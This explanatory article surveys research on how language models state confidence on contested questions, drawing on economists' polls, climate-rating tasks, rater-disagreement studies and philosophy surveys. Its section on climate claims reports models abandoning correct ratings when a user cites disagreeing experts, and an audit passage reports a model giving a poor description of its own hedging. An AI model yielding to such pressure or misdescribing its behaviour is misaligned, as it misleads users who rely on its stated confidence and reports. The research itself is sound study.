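# Confidence compression in language models on questions that divide experts

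## What would it mean for a model's confidence to be compressed?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can state a level of confidence along with an answer. Confidence compression is a descriptive name, not an established term, for a pattern in which this stated confidence varies less than it should, so that a strong case looks like a moderate one. The pattern matters most on contested questions, where informed experts hold substantially different answers, because a reader cannot look up who is right and may have little to go on besides the model's stated confidence. It is disputed whether middling answers to such questions are a fault at all.

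The Kent Clark Center's *AI and Growth* describes a poll of academic economists on whether AI adoption will substantially raise the growth of real income per head in the United States and Western Europe over the next ten years. When responses were weighted by confidence, 46% of the US panel agreed or strongly agreed, 47% were uncertain and 8% disagreed. The European panel split in almost the same way. Suppose two models both answer yes to this question, but the first puts the chance at 60% and the second at 90%. They take the same stance (the side a model favours) but differ in stated confidence (the certainty a model reports in its output as a number, a scale point or a phrase). A test that records only yes or no would not distinguish the two replies.

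The economists' own stances can be a poor guide to their confidence. The Kent Clark Center's *AI and Productivity Growth*, a related poll, lists each panellist's vote next to a separate confidence score. Christian Leuz and Maristella Botticini both voted "Agree", Leuz with a confidence of 2 and Botticini with 7. Costas Meghir voted "Uncertain" with a confidence of 10, which is consistent because someone can be quite sure that the evidence leaves a matter open. "Agree" and "strongly agree" are awkward measures of certainty because each label combines the side taken with the strength of the conviction.

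### Measuring a model's certainty

The most direct way to measure a model's confidence is to ask it for a probability, a score from 0 to 100 or a choice among verbal labels. This works even on commercial models whose internals are closed to outsiders, but the answer depends heavily on the form of the request. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, put factual and mathematical questions to five small open models and elicited confidence in three formats: a whole number up to 100, one of five labels, and a decision to answer or pass. If the formats all measured the same underlying quantity, they should rank the answers in roughly the same order. The correlations between them were 0.13, −0.07 and 0.25, against a minimum of 0.60 set in advance. In the number format, 13,121 of 15,000 responses were 90 or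 higher. These models had at most 7 billion parameters and the questions had known answers, so the result may not carry over to frontier models on contested questions. Still, it is a reason not to treat a stated number as a direct measurement of a model's confidence.

A second measure is token probability. A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next piece of text, or token, and then selecting one. If the prompt asks for only "Yes" or "No", a researcher can read off the probability of "Yes". This takes little computation, but *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (Tao, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) points out that commercial services typically withhold the access it requires. With longer answers, the model also divides its probability among phrases that mean much the same thing, such as "Yes, probably" and "I think so". A low probability for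 either phrase may therefore reflect uncertainty about wording rather than about the answer. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) identifies this mixing of wording with meaning as a basic difficulty in applying older methods to language models.

The usual way to estimate confidence without access to a model's internals is to measure agreement across repeated samples. The researcher asks the same question perhaps ten times, with some randomness in the model's output, groups the answers by meaning and checks how large the biggest group is. This multiplies the computation required. On a contested question, it also measures how stable the model's answer is, which is different from how strongly the model believes it. A model that replies "yes, 60%" in all ten runs has perfect agreement but a stated confidence of only 60%.

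*Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) also lists probes and self-evaluation as methods for estimating confidence. Probes are small classifiers that estimate it from a model's internal activations. In self-evaluation, the model judges whether its own earlier answer is true.

### Calibration and the Brier score

A model is well calibrated when its stated probabilities match how often its claims prove true, so about 70% of the claims to which it gives 70% should be true. Calibration is a property of a set of answers, so neither the 60% reply nor the 90% reply about economic growth can be well or badly calibrated by itself. The usual summary statistic, expected calibration error, sorts answers into bins by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins.

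The Brier score starts from the single answer. It takes the squared gap between the stated probability c and the outcome y, which is 1 if the claim proves true and 0 if it proves false, and averages over n questions:

Brier = (1/n) × Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

Lower scores are better. If AI raises growth substantially, the 60% reply scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 and the 90% reply scores 0.01. If it does not, they score 0.36 and 0.81. The 90% reply is therefore better by 0.15 when it is right and worse by 0.45 when it is wrong, so it does better on average only if claims of this kind come true more than three times in four.

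Calibration alone is a weak test for compression, because a model can give every question the same confidence and still be perfectly calibrated. Xia and colleagues simulated questions whose difficulty ran evenly from trivial to impossible, so that half of all answers were correct. A forecaster that always output 0.5 had a calibration error of zero and a Brier score of 0.25. A forecaster that adjusted its confidence to the difficulty of each question had almost the same calibration error (0.01) but a better Brier score (0.17).

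Ghosh and colleagues found a milder version of this in real models. On the 842 questions with all measures available, verbal confidence had about half the calibration error of agreement across samples (0.037 against 0.070), but also half the resolution, the component of the Brier score that rewards telling right answers from wrong ones. The verbal scores stayed close to the models' overall success rate of 28%, which is enough to keep calibration error low.

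### Compression as a slope

A more exact definition needs something for stated confidence to track. Call that the reference, and compare the two on a logarithmic scale:

logit(stated) = a + b × logit(reference), where logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p))

The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds. It is 0 at 50%, about 2.2 at 90% and about −2.2 at 10%. When a is 0 and b is 1, the model's reports match the reference exactly. When b is below 1, the reports are compressed, meaning they vary less than the reference. When b is 0, the model gives the same number in every case, and when b is above 1, its reports vary more than the reference.

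Take a = 0 and b = 0.5. Halving the logarithm of the odds is the same as taking their square root, so odds of 9 to 1 become 3 to 1:

| Reference | Odds | Square root of odds | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 1.5 | 1.22 | 0.55 |
| 0.90 | 9 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 9.95 | about 0.91 |

In the last row, confidence falls by only eight percentage points, but the chance of error rises from one in a hundred to one in eleven. The calculation also works in reverse. If the model that gave economic growth a 60% chance were compressed to this degree, its 60% would correspond to a reference of about 69%, but nobody could tell from one reply whether it was compressed.

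The intercept a sets where the numbers bunch, which need not be at 50%. Psychologists have long fitted the same line to human judgments. *Dissecting Bayes*, a study of how people estimate probabilities from small samples, gives Zhang and Maloney's version, which replaces a with (1 − b) × logit(p₀), where p₀ is the one probability that the distortion leaves unchanged. With b = 0.5 and p₀ at 70%, a reference of 50% becomes about 60% and a reference of 90% becomes about 82%. So a model whose answers all fall near 70%, or even near 90%, may be just as compressed as one whose answers fall near 50%.

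Some published slopes have the opposite meaning and are easy to misread. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) predicts outcomes from prices in betting markets on real events, so a slope above 1 means that prices are too close to 50%. For political contracts between two days and a week before resolution, the slope was 1.83, which turns a price of 70 cents into a chance of roughly 83%. Moving probabilities away from 50% by a fixed rule like this is called extremizing.

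The same judgments can look overconfident or underconfident depending on the direction of the analysis. Erev et al. (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, reanalysed three studies of human judgment and found underconfidence when they treated stated probability as a function of objective probability, and overconfidence when they reversed the two. Random error in the judgments was enough to produce both effects. If the reference consists of a few rough expert ratings, noise in those ratings will also push the fitted b below 1, even for a model that tracks the true value exactly. A slope below 1 is therefore a reason to suspect compression, but doesn't prove it.

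### The choice of reference

The strictest reference for a model's confidence is the outcome. It can show that a model is too cautious about the world, but only if the questions resolve and there are enough of them to estimate frequencies. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) describes an image classifier that identified possibly cancerous blood cells with 94% accuracy but gave probabilities far less certain than that accuracy warranted. Its training labels came from human probability judgments, and it learned a human level of certainty from them. Contested questions seldom allow this check. The economists' question will take ten years to resolve, and many philosophical questions never will.

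An expert's confidence rating is available immediately, but it can only show whether the model sounds more or less sure than the experts. The experts may be badly calibrated. A rating of 7 out of 10 is also not a probability of 70%, so anyone using ratings in the formula must first decide how to convert them. The result can also depend on which expert scale is used. *Silicon Experts* (Gürdal and Torul, 2026) found that models almost never chose "Strongly Agree" on economic propositions, yet reported higher confidence scores on average than the economists (7.47 against 5.78 out of 10).

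The remaining candidate is the model's own internal estimate, taken from token probabilities, activations or repeated samples. The test is then whether the output matches the certainty implicit in the computation, and a model could pass it while being wrong about nearly everything. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) calls such a match faithful calibration, as distinct from factual calibration. It reports figures for one model, QwQ-32B, on a set of very hard expert questions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the wording of the model's reasoning averaged 0.55 for decisiveness. Three internal estimates of its confidence averaged 0.82, 0.70 and 0.61, so the wording was too mild by any of them. But only 11% of its answers were correct, and relative to that accuracy the same wording was far too bold. These averages cannot establish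 a slope, which depends on how the numbers vary from case to case. They do show that "underconfident" is an incomplete description without a named reference, and that the three internal estimates differ from one another.

### Hedged wording, refusal and agreement between models

Hedging is wording that weakens or avoids commitment, such as "it depends" or "arguably". It often accompanies a middling estimate, but a model can also surround a 95% estimate with caveats or state a 55% estimate flatly. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found that language models read probability phrases as more probable than people do, so using one model to convert another's hedges into numbers could introduce bias.

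A model's decision to refuse depends on the consequences of a wrong answer as well as on its confidence. In the answer-or-pass format that Ghosh and colleagues used, a correct answer earned one point, a wrong one lost two and a pass scored zero. Under those rules, answering scores better than passing on average whenever the chance of being right exceeds two thirds. Yet the models passed on 26.8% of the questions for which they had stated a confidence of 90 or more. Recording those passes as low confidence would contradict the confidence the models stated. Tao and colleagues leave refusals out when they measure calibration, and count them as zero confidence only when they test how well confidence separates right answers from wrong.

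Agreement between models is also distinct from compressed confidence. If ten models all answer yes at 95%, they agree and their stated confidence is high. If five answer yes and five answer no, each at 55%, they are as divided as possible, and their confidence may well be compressed. Gürdal and Torul report that models converge on economic questions, which is evidence about the variety of opinion among models but leaves open each model's stated confidence.

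### Calibration or habit

There are two rival explanations for a model's moderate confidence on contested questions. On the calibration reading, the model gives 60% because the evidence supports about 60%. The case for either side is likely to be weaker where experts divide than on settled questions, so moderate confidence may be rational. The model's stated confidence would then vary little across contested questions because the confidence justified by the evidence also varies little.

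On the habit reading, the moderation is a way of speaking that the model learned in training. The main suspected cause is preference training, which pushes a model towards responses that people, or models standing in for them, rate more highly. Gürdal and Torul attribute the missing "Strongly Agree" answers to training of this general kind, and report that the models' written justifications express more conviction than the labels they choose. If they are right, stated confidence should stay moderate even where the evidence is strong, whereas the calibration reading predicts that it would rise.

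## Do models report less certainty where experts disagree?

One way to test these two readings is to compare a model's confidence on questions that experts consider settled with its confidence on questions that divide them. In the largest comparison of this kind, Gürdal and Torul gave language models propositions that academic economists had voted on. The models' labels looked cautious but their confidence scores did not, and some models barely lowered those scores when the economists were split.

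### Economists and models on the same propositions

The economists sit on three panels (US, European and finance) that the Kent Clark Center polls on policy and markets. The comparison covers 179 economists and 885 propositions from November 2011 to January 2026, with 45,983 individual responses. The 15 models came from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek, and ranged from older systems such as Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gürdal and Torul told each model to answer as an expert academic economist, choose one of five labels, give its reasoning in one or two sentences and report its confidence from 1 to 10. They used only one wording of the prompt, so another might have produced somewhat different answers.

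The table shows the percentage of responses in each category. The last column shows an estimate of the position implied by the models' written reasoning, made using a method explained below.

| Answer | Economists' votes | Models' labels | Models' reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly Agree | 13.1 | 0.1 | 22.3 |
| Agree | 33.3 | 59.9 | 24.2 |
| Uncertain | 21.0 | 12.5 | 18.7 |
| Disagree | 11.6 | 24.8 | 20.9 |
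| Strongly Disagree | 3.1 | 2.7 | 13.9 |
| No opinion | 17.9 | not offered | not offered |

Models chose "Uncertain" less often than the economists did, and the gap widens when only economists who gave an opinion are counted (12.5% for models against about 26% for economists). Models almost never chose "Strongly Agree", which could suggest hedging, but they chose "Strongly Disagree" almost as often as the economists did, so their range of answers was narrower only at the positive end. Use of "Uncertain" also differed widely between companies' models, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 choosing it on 32.9% of propositions and Grok 4.1 on 0.7%.

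Part of the gap may come from comparing individual votes with something closer to an average. The 13.1% includes votes from economists whose colleagues were much less sure. A model that gave the profession's typical view would choose the extreme label less often than individual economists do, even if it had no habit of hedging. But this seems unlikely to bring the rate down to one in a thousand on a list that includes settled textbook propositions.

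The newest model from each company reported higher average confidence than the economists, ranging from 6.49 (Claude Sonnet 4.6) to 8.41 (Grok 4.1), compared with the economists' 5.78. But the models used fewer of the available scores. Gürdal and Torul measured this with entropy, which would be 0 bits for someone who always gave the same score and about 3.3 bits for someone who used all ten equally often. The economists' scores had an entropy of 3.17 bits. Gemini 1.5 Pro had the highest entropy of the models, at 2.50 bits, and Claude 3 Haiku had only 1.07, roughly what alternating between two scores would produce.

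Comparing the ranges is a little unfair to the models, because each model is a single respondent, while the economists are 179 people with different ideas of what a 7 means. Those differences explain some of the economists' spread, such as the 2 and the 7 that Leuz and Botticini attached to the same vote. Comparing each model with individual economists would be fairer.

Gürdal and Torul tested more directly whether confidence falls on divided questions. They measured division by the standard deviation of the economists' votes, with the labels numbered 1 to 5. Confidence fell as this spread grew for the newest model from every company, but by very different amounts. When the spread grows by half a point, fitted confidence falls by about 1.25 points out of 10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and about 0.35 for Grok 4.1, so a Grok user would hardly notice the difference between a settled question and a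 divided one.

The models agreed with the economists far less often on divided questions. On some of the most disputed groups of topics, particularly in finance and macroeconomics, they matched the economists' most common vote less than 40% of the time, while their confidence stayed high. Gürdal and Torul call this overconfidence and find that all 15 models are overconfident on average. But the most common vote is not necessarily correct, so the evidence of overconfidence is weaker than it sounds. On a divided question, that vote may have the support of only 40% of the panel, and a model that sides with the other 60% may well be right. Gürdal and Torul acknowledge that their measure does not separate agreement with the leading view from correctness.

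On the most divided third of propositions, Grok 4, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were more likely to match the most common vote when they reported higher confidence. For Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 3.1 Pro, there was almost no relation between reported confidence and matching that vote.

### Conviction in the written reasoning

To get behind the labels, Gürdal and Torul also placed each model's written reasoning on the five-point scale. They first had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write five sample justifications for every proposition, one for each label. Then they turned all the texts into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning in such a way that similar texts have similar lists. Finally they compared a model's reasoning with the five samples and divided 100% of weight among the labels according to similarity:

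weight on label k = exp(sₖ / 0.01) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ / 0.01)

Here sₖ is the similarity between the model's reasoning and the sample for label k, and the sum runs over all five labels. By this measure, "Strongly Agree" received 22.3% of the weight but made up 0.1% of the actual labels, and "Strongly Disagree" received 13.9% of the weight but made up 2.7% of the labels. On the face of it, the models express strong views in their reasoning and then choose moderate labels, which would mean that the labels have a narrower range than the reasoning.

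Some of this may not be real conviction, because dividing by 0.01 makes the measure very sensitive. If a piece of reasoning is more similar to one sample than to another by only 0.03, on a scale where identical texts score 1, the closer sample's label gets about 20 times the weight. Word choice may create a gap that small between two short arguments about the same proposition. Gürdal and Torul report that their main findings hold under moderate changes to the divisor, but the similarities themselves could still be noisy.

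The totals are also not far from 20% for each label, which is what an uninformative measure would give on average. The positions inferred from reasoning match the economists' votes less well than the labels do. For Gemini 3.0 Flash, the best performer, the labels matched the most common vote on 64.6% of propositions, while the inferred positions matched it on 37.6%. A real difference between models' reasoning and their labels could cause such a drop, but so could a noisy measure. It would help to know whether economists' written comments also look more extreme than their votes, but the comparison uses only the votes.

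A further test gave little support to the idea that models report more confidence when their reasoning points clearly to one label than when it is spread over several. The correlation was not significant in 12 of the 15 models. In the other three it was at most 0.08 in absolute value, and in one of those it ran opposite to the prediction. Gürdal and Torul conclude that the score comes from a process largely separate from the reasoning. The same noise that could exaggerate the conviction in the reasoning could also hide a connection, so I would not put much weight on either result alone.

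### Guessing the confidence of climate scientists

Climate science allows a different kind of test because reports from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses the field, rate confidence in individual statements. The IPCC bases these ratings on the quality of the evidence and the agreement among scientists. Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, asked models to guess the hidden ratings of 300 statements from ClimateX, a dataset of 8,094 rated sentences. They scored the ratings from 0 ("low") to 3 ("very high").

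The task asks a model what experts think, which is different from asking how sure the model is. Every model's guesses rose on average with the true ratings, but the slopes were only 0.049 for Gemma-Instruct-7B, the lowest, to 0.360 for Mixtral-8x22B, the highest. Over the three rating steps from a "low" statement to a "very high" one, Gemma's average guess rose by about 0.15 and Mixtral's by about 1.1. Both slopes are far below 1, which would mean full tracking, although this scale counts rating steps and not the logarithm of the odds.

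Such a slope looks like compression, but simple ignorance can produce it too. Imagine a forecaster who knows the usual mix of ratings but has no idea which statement received which. To keep the squared error small, the forecaster should guess the average every time, so the slope is zero. With some knowledge of the subject, the best guess moves part of the way towards the true rating. For a forecaster who always gives the best estimate that the available information allows, the slope works out as

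slope = Cov(guess, rating) / Var(rating) = Var(guess) / Var(rating) = R²

Var is the variance and Cov the covariance, a measure of how much two quantities vary together. The second step holds because the errors of a best estimate are uncorrelated with the estimate. R² is the share of the variation in ratings that the forecaster's information explains. A forecaster who could explain 36% of the variation and had no tendency to hedge would therefore produce a slope of 0.36.

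The accuracy figures suggest that lack of knowledge was a large part of the problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model without web search, chose the right rating 48.7% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing and 36.2% for three college-educated people without climate expertise. With search, the same model reached 89.3%. It may often have found the exact sentence with its rating, so the higher figure reflects lookup more than judgement. But a model with a fixed tendency to avoid the ends of the scale would have kept avoiding them even with search, and this one evidently used the whole scale once it had the information.

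Nearly every model also guessed too high on average, by 0.283 of a step for GPT-4o and 0.444 for Llama 3 70B, and the overestimates were concentrated on statements that scientists had rated "low" or "medium". When Lacombe and colleagues let Gemini 2.5 Flash reason for longer, the overestimate grew. So the average guesses covered a narrower range than the ratings did, but the models overstated weak claims rather than lowering their confidence in general.

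Koneru, Joe and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models*, ran a similar guessing task with 770 claims from the fourth and fifth US National Climate Assessments. They tested 19 open models of up to 32 billion parameters and read each answer from the token probabilities of four letters, one for each rating. They used four amounts of background text, ranging from the claim alone to the claim with the full evidence, its gaps and the experts' explanation of their rating. They combined these with four kinds of user message, one neutral and three that pushed for a wrong rating by stating a belief, expressing doubt or citing other experts, which made 16 conditions.

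Accuracy is hard to interpret because 53.9% of the claims had the same rating, "high". With only the claim and a neutral user, Mistral-7B was right 52.9% of the time, slightly less often than a program that always answered "high". The much smaller Gemma-3-270M scored 54.2% both with a neutral user and with one who cited experts, which is about what a nearly constant answer would score. A model that gave nearly the same answer to every claim would have a very narrow range across claims, but that range would not show whether the model was cautious.

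Pressure from the user had a much clearer effect. When the user cited experts who supposedly disagreed with the true rating, Mistral-7B fell from 52.9% to 4.3% and Qwen2.5-7B from 50.5% to 7.4%. The suggested rating was always at the far end of the scale, and about three quarters of the claims had a true rating of "high" or "very high", so the pressure was mostly towards "low". So a model can report low confidence because the user sounds doubtful, even where the experts are sure.

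More context did not always improve accuracy. With the same appeal to experts, Gemma-3-12B was right on 26.9% of claims when given the claim alone, but on only 11.7% when also given the evidence and a description of the research gaps. Adding the experts' explanation of their rating raised accuracy to 47.3%. The description of the gaps seems to have made the user's objection more persuasive.

Koneru and colleagues also measured how widely a model spread its probability over the four ratings. The variance stayed between 0.067 and 0.093 for Qwen2.5-32B and between 0.574 and 0.592 for Phi-4. The variance reflects how sure a model is about which rating the experts chose for a claim. A model that put all its probability on "low" would have a variance of zero. The models therefore differed widely on this measure, but it does not show lower confidence in the claims or a narrower range of ratings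 across them.

### Confidence when human raters split

A simpler way to study disagreement is to have several people judge the same items, then compare a model's confidence on unanimous and split cases. Researchers then know how much people disagree on every item, but the items are usually small classification decisions, unlike broad questions about the future of economic growth.

*Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (Burleigh, 2026) used 2,100 decisions about whether a high-school student had shown a particular kind of understanding in a conversation with a mathematics chatbot. Three expert raters all agreed on 1,887 of the decisions and split two to one on the other 213. Three small commercial models judged the same cases and then gave the probability that each judgement was correct. Accuracy in the table means agreement with the majority of raters.

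| Model | Confidence, unanimous | Confidence, split | Overall accuracy | Distinct confidence values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.909 | 0.833 | 91.7% | 13 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.824 | 0.769 | 88.2% | 36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.994 | 0.980 | 89.5% | 3 |

All three models reported less confidence where the raters disagreed. They were also less confident about decisions that had taken the raters longer, so the drop is probably related to real difficulty. For Claude Haiku, the drop was larger than one standard deviation of its scores. For Gemini Flash-Lite, it was 1.4 percentage points, which is statistically clear over 2,100 decisions but too small to be useful to anyone reading a single answer. Gemini's scores were bunched in a very narrow range near 100%.

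Across all the decisions, GPT-5.4 nano was the only one of the three models that was noticeably underconfident, with average confidence of about 0.82 and accuracy of 0.88. Claude Haiku's average confidence of 0.90 was close to its accuracy, and Gemini's 0.99 was well above its accuracy. When the raters split two to one, all three models still reported confidence above two thirds, although no answer could match a randomly chosen rater more than two thirds of the time.

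Some systems show practically no sensitivity to disagreement. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (Yadav, 2026) mainly examines a cheap commercial content-moderation model that returns probabilities instead of text. These probabilities are direct outputs of the system, so they differ from a chatbot's stated confidence. The test used 142,658 online comments for which the share of human raters who found each one toxic was known. If the model's uncertainty followed the raters', its probability should have moved towards 50% when they were evenly divided. The correlation between the model's uncertainty and the raters' was −0.04, which is practically zero.

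The model's probabilities were too extreme. On a random sample of ordinary comments, when it gave a 97% chance that a comment was toxic, only 49% of raters on average agreed. It was often most certain about sarcastic or coded remarks, on which people were split. If anything, this is the reverse of compression, which would mean lower confidence or a narrower range of probabilities.

Yadav recovered some of the missing information by asking the model about six narrower properties, such as threats, insults and obscenity. Raters tended to disagree more about comments on which the model was more undecided across those answers, with a correlation of 0.60. But the method did no better than chance at finding disputed comments in a hate-speech dataset from another platform. In a smaller comparison on 435 comments, the uncertainty of gpt-oss-120b, a general language model, identified disputed comments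 only slightly better than chance. A classifier trained on the original comment collection did much better, so a system's confidence can follow human disagreement if it has learned from suitable data.

Newer general models may do better on some material. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) groups texts from BABE, a collection of news sentences labelled for bias, by how strongly a model's probabilities favour one label. People disagreed more on the texts where the models Luna and Sonnet 5 were less certain, but the relation was weaker and uneven for Qwen3-32B. This result concerns the order of the texts and is little evidence of whether the range of probabilities was too narrow.

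Models can also disagree with each other even when each one sounds sure. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), the labels from 13 models varied much more on texts that had divided human coders than on texts the coders had labeled unanimously. This result concerns the models' stances and doesn't show lower stated confidence or a narrower range. Similarly, in the economics data, two models chose the same label 79.6% of the time on the most settled third of propositions, but 61.0% of the time on the most divided third. Asking several models may therefore reveal a dispute that one model's confidence score doesn't show. It will still understate the dispute, because pairs of economists agreed only 31.2% of the time on those divided propositions.

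### Contested claims with no hedge

An automated audit gives the clearest counterexample to the idea that models always hedge on contested questions. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) used one model to look for patterns in another's behaviour, with statistical checks to limit false discoveries. In one task, Gemini 3.5 Flash searched for topics on which gpt-4o-mini, an older small model, would state contested claims without any hedging words. The questions it suggested included whether seed oils cause inflammation and what caused the collapse of Bronze Age civilisations.

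A program counted the hedging words in each reply. A topic qualified if the share of replies without any was significantly above 33%, since the researchers expected a well-calibrated model to hedge at least 67% of the time on contested topics. Each run allowed 600 questions. With the researchers' own search method, a run produced about 12 patterns on average, and 11.7 of them held up when the auditing model retested each on 100 new questions. So gpt-4o-mini regularly answered many kinds of contested question without hedging.

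The audit gives no estimate of how common this is, because the search targeted such topics and returned to promising ones. A topic could qualify even if the model hedged in more than half of its replies. The absence of hedging words is also only a rough sign of confidence. For example, "Historians disagree about the cause" may contain none of the words on the list, yet it makes clear that the matter is open. The audit shows less hedging than its designers thought appropriate on selected topics, but it cannot show whether stated confidence was high, low or narrow in range.

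Asking gpt-4o-mini where it hedged was a poor substitute for testing it. When Madras and colleagues had the auditor base its hypotheses on the model's own description, the auditor proposed an average of 7.5 patterns per run, and fewer than one passed the later check.

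## Do models take sides on questions that divide philosophers?

Philosophy is useful for studying hedging because philosophers have recorded their disagreements in unusual detail. In autumn 2020, the PhilPapers Survey invited 7,685 academic philosophers to take positions on up to 100 questions, and 1,785 completed it. Many questions had no majority answer. For example, 38% favoured the view that abstract objects such as numbers exist, and 42% favoured the view that they do not. Respondents could either "accept" a view or "lean toward" it, which gives a rough record of confidence. The headline percentages combine these two groups, so they show how philosophers divide but not how sure each one is, a limitation shared by most surveys of language models.

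### Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, a player faces two boxes and may take either both or only the second. The first contains $1,000. A very reliable predictor has already guessed the player's choice. The predictor put $1 million in the second box if it guessed that the player would take only that box, and otherwise left the second box empty.

Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time. A player who takes one box can expect 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, while a player who takes both can expect 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. Evidential decision theory therefore favors taking one box, because it treats the choice as evidence about what the boxes contain. Causal decision theory considers only what the choice can cause. The contents are already fixed when the player chooses, so taking both boxes always yields $1,000 more than taking one.

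In PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 31% of respondents chose one box in Newcomb's problem and 39% chose two, while the rest gave other answers. These figures leave out 714 respondents who skipped the question or did not know the problem well enough. Specialists were much less divided. Of the 48 decision theorists counted in *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, 21% chose one box and 73% chose two. *A survey of polls on Newcomb's problem* summarises work by Caspar Oesterheld and Johannes Treutlein, who found that groups outside academic philosophy split more evenly and tended to prefer one box.

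### A unanimous vote for one box

Language models are hardly divided on Newcomb's problem. *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing*, a blog post from June 2025, reports that nine models all took one box, though Mistral Small did so only after a follow-up message told it to choose. *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder* reports the same result for seven models from early 2026, including Claude Opus 4.5, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3. A poll by the AI vendor Opper also found it in six newer models. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 chose one box in all five runs of the PhilPapers questions.

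These results count against the idea that models simply mirror the division among experts. About 44% of the philosophers who picked a side chose one box. If seven models each independently chose one box with that probability, all seven would do so about three times in a thousand. The models are not independent, because they learn from overlapping text, so they could easily share a preference. But their shared preference for one box differs from that of academic philosophers and is the opposite of the specialists' view.

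The models' preference for one-boxing may come from another group. *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* cites a 2013 survey of readers of LessWrong, a forum with a long-standing interest in decision theory, in which 63% favoured one box and 7% favoured two. Models that picked up the majority view from writing like that on the forum would all agree without having worked the problem out. Further training can also change a model's views on decision theory, as discussed later.

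We can also learn very little about the models' confidence from the vote. If ten models each give one-boxing a 60% chance of being the right choice, and each must pick the side it favours, the vote is 10 to 0. Ten models at 95% would produce the same result. The vote would separate the two groups only if each model chose at random in proportion to its confidence. A 10 to 0 result would then be rare at 60% (0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6% of the time) and common at 95% (0.95¹⁰, or about 60%). Models' answers do vary from run to run, but not necessarily in proportion to their stated confidence, so five one-box answers out of five are compatible with either 60% or 95% confidence.

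A unanimous vote is therefore evidence of narrowed disagreement, meaning that models' stances differ less than experts' do, but not of compressed confidence. The ten models at 60% all agree, yet their confidence could be compressed, well calibrated or too high.

A vote for one box is an even weaker guide to a model's confidence in the theory behind it, because a model could be almost certain that causal decision theory is correct and still recommend one box. *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder* quotes Brian Tomasik's argument that the better choice is worth an extra $999,000 if one-boxers are right, but only an extra $1,000 if two-boxers are right. Someone who is unsure which theory is correct and is willing to weigh the money this way should therefore take one box as long as one-boxers have more than about a 0.1% chance of being right.

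### How confident were the one-boxers?

*Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder* also reports some of the models' confidences, which its author asked them to state as percentages. DeepSeek V3.2 recommended one box with 70% confidence, which is bold compared with the specialists' view. Only about 22% of the decision theorists who picked a side chose one box, so a model that deferred to them would give one-boxing much less than 50%.

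The author then reduced the prize in the second box from $1 million to $1,001, following Tomasik's suggestion. For a prize of M dollars and a predictor with accuracy p, taking one box has an expected value of p × M and taking both has an expected value of 1,000 + (1 − p) × M. The two are equal when

p = (M + 1,000) / (2M)

With $1 million at stake, one-boxing has the higher expected payoff if the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. With $1,001, the predictor must be right more than 99.95% of the time. DeepSeek assumed an accuracy of 99%, calculated expected payoffs of about $991 for one box and $1,010 for both, and switched to two boxes with 95% confidence.

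The rise from 70% to 95% makes sense because evidential and causal reasoning give opposite answers in the original problem, but both recommend taking two boxes when the prize is smaller and the accuracy is 99%. The calibration reading predicts this sort of increase when the case for one side gets stronger. This is one conversation with one model, but it shows that DeepSeek could report high confidence on a philosophical puzzle.

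Kimi K2.5 also switched, while Gemini 3 kept its answer but became much less confident. Grok 4 got the same expected values as DeepSeek but still chose one box. The post's author suggests that Grok was more principled and that the models that switched were choosing the higher expected payoff. But choosing the higher expected payoff can also be principled. An evidential decision theorist who assumed 99% accuracy would take one box in the original problem and both boxes in the new one, so the switch alone doesn't show that a model was weakly committed to its first answer.

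The same exercise included the Smoking Lesion problem, in which a gene causes both a desire to smoke and cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. Causal decision theory allows smoking, and a simple version of evidential decision theory forbids it. All the models that answered chose to smoke, most with very high confidence and Kimi with low confidence. In a third puzzle, Sleeping Beauty, the models all gave one third as the probability that a coin had landed heads. Claude sometimes switched to one half, with 55% confidence, after reading a series of arguments for that answer and discussing them at length.

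These figures are only illustrative. The author warns that slightly different prompts produced notably different confidences, and that asking for a "personal" answer may have influenced the results. Qwen3-Max later refused a question because of that word. Two of the models ran on accounts that may have stored the author's preferences, although repeating the questions anonymously gave about the same results. ChatGPT was sometimes more confident about Newcomb's problem than about Sleeping Beauty and sometimes less. Fitting a slope or comparing the models' caution would require many repeated runs.

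### Agreement across the wider survey

Models also agree on many philosophical questions other than Newcomb's problem. David Freeborn, a philosopher at Northeastern University's London campus, gave the PhilPapers Survey to a range of models. Northeastern University's *What Philosophical Views do AIs Take?* reports that most models often agreed with each other even on questions that divided philosophers. Freeborn says models tend to "compress the disagreement space", meaning that their stances vary less. This finding doesn't show how sure any model was.

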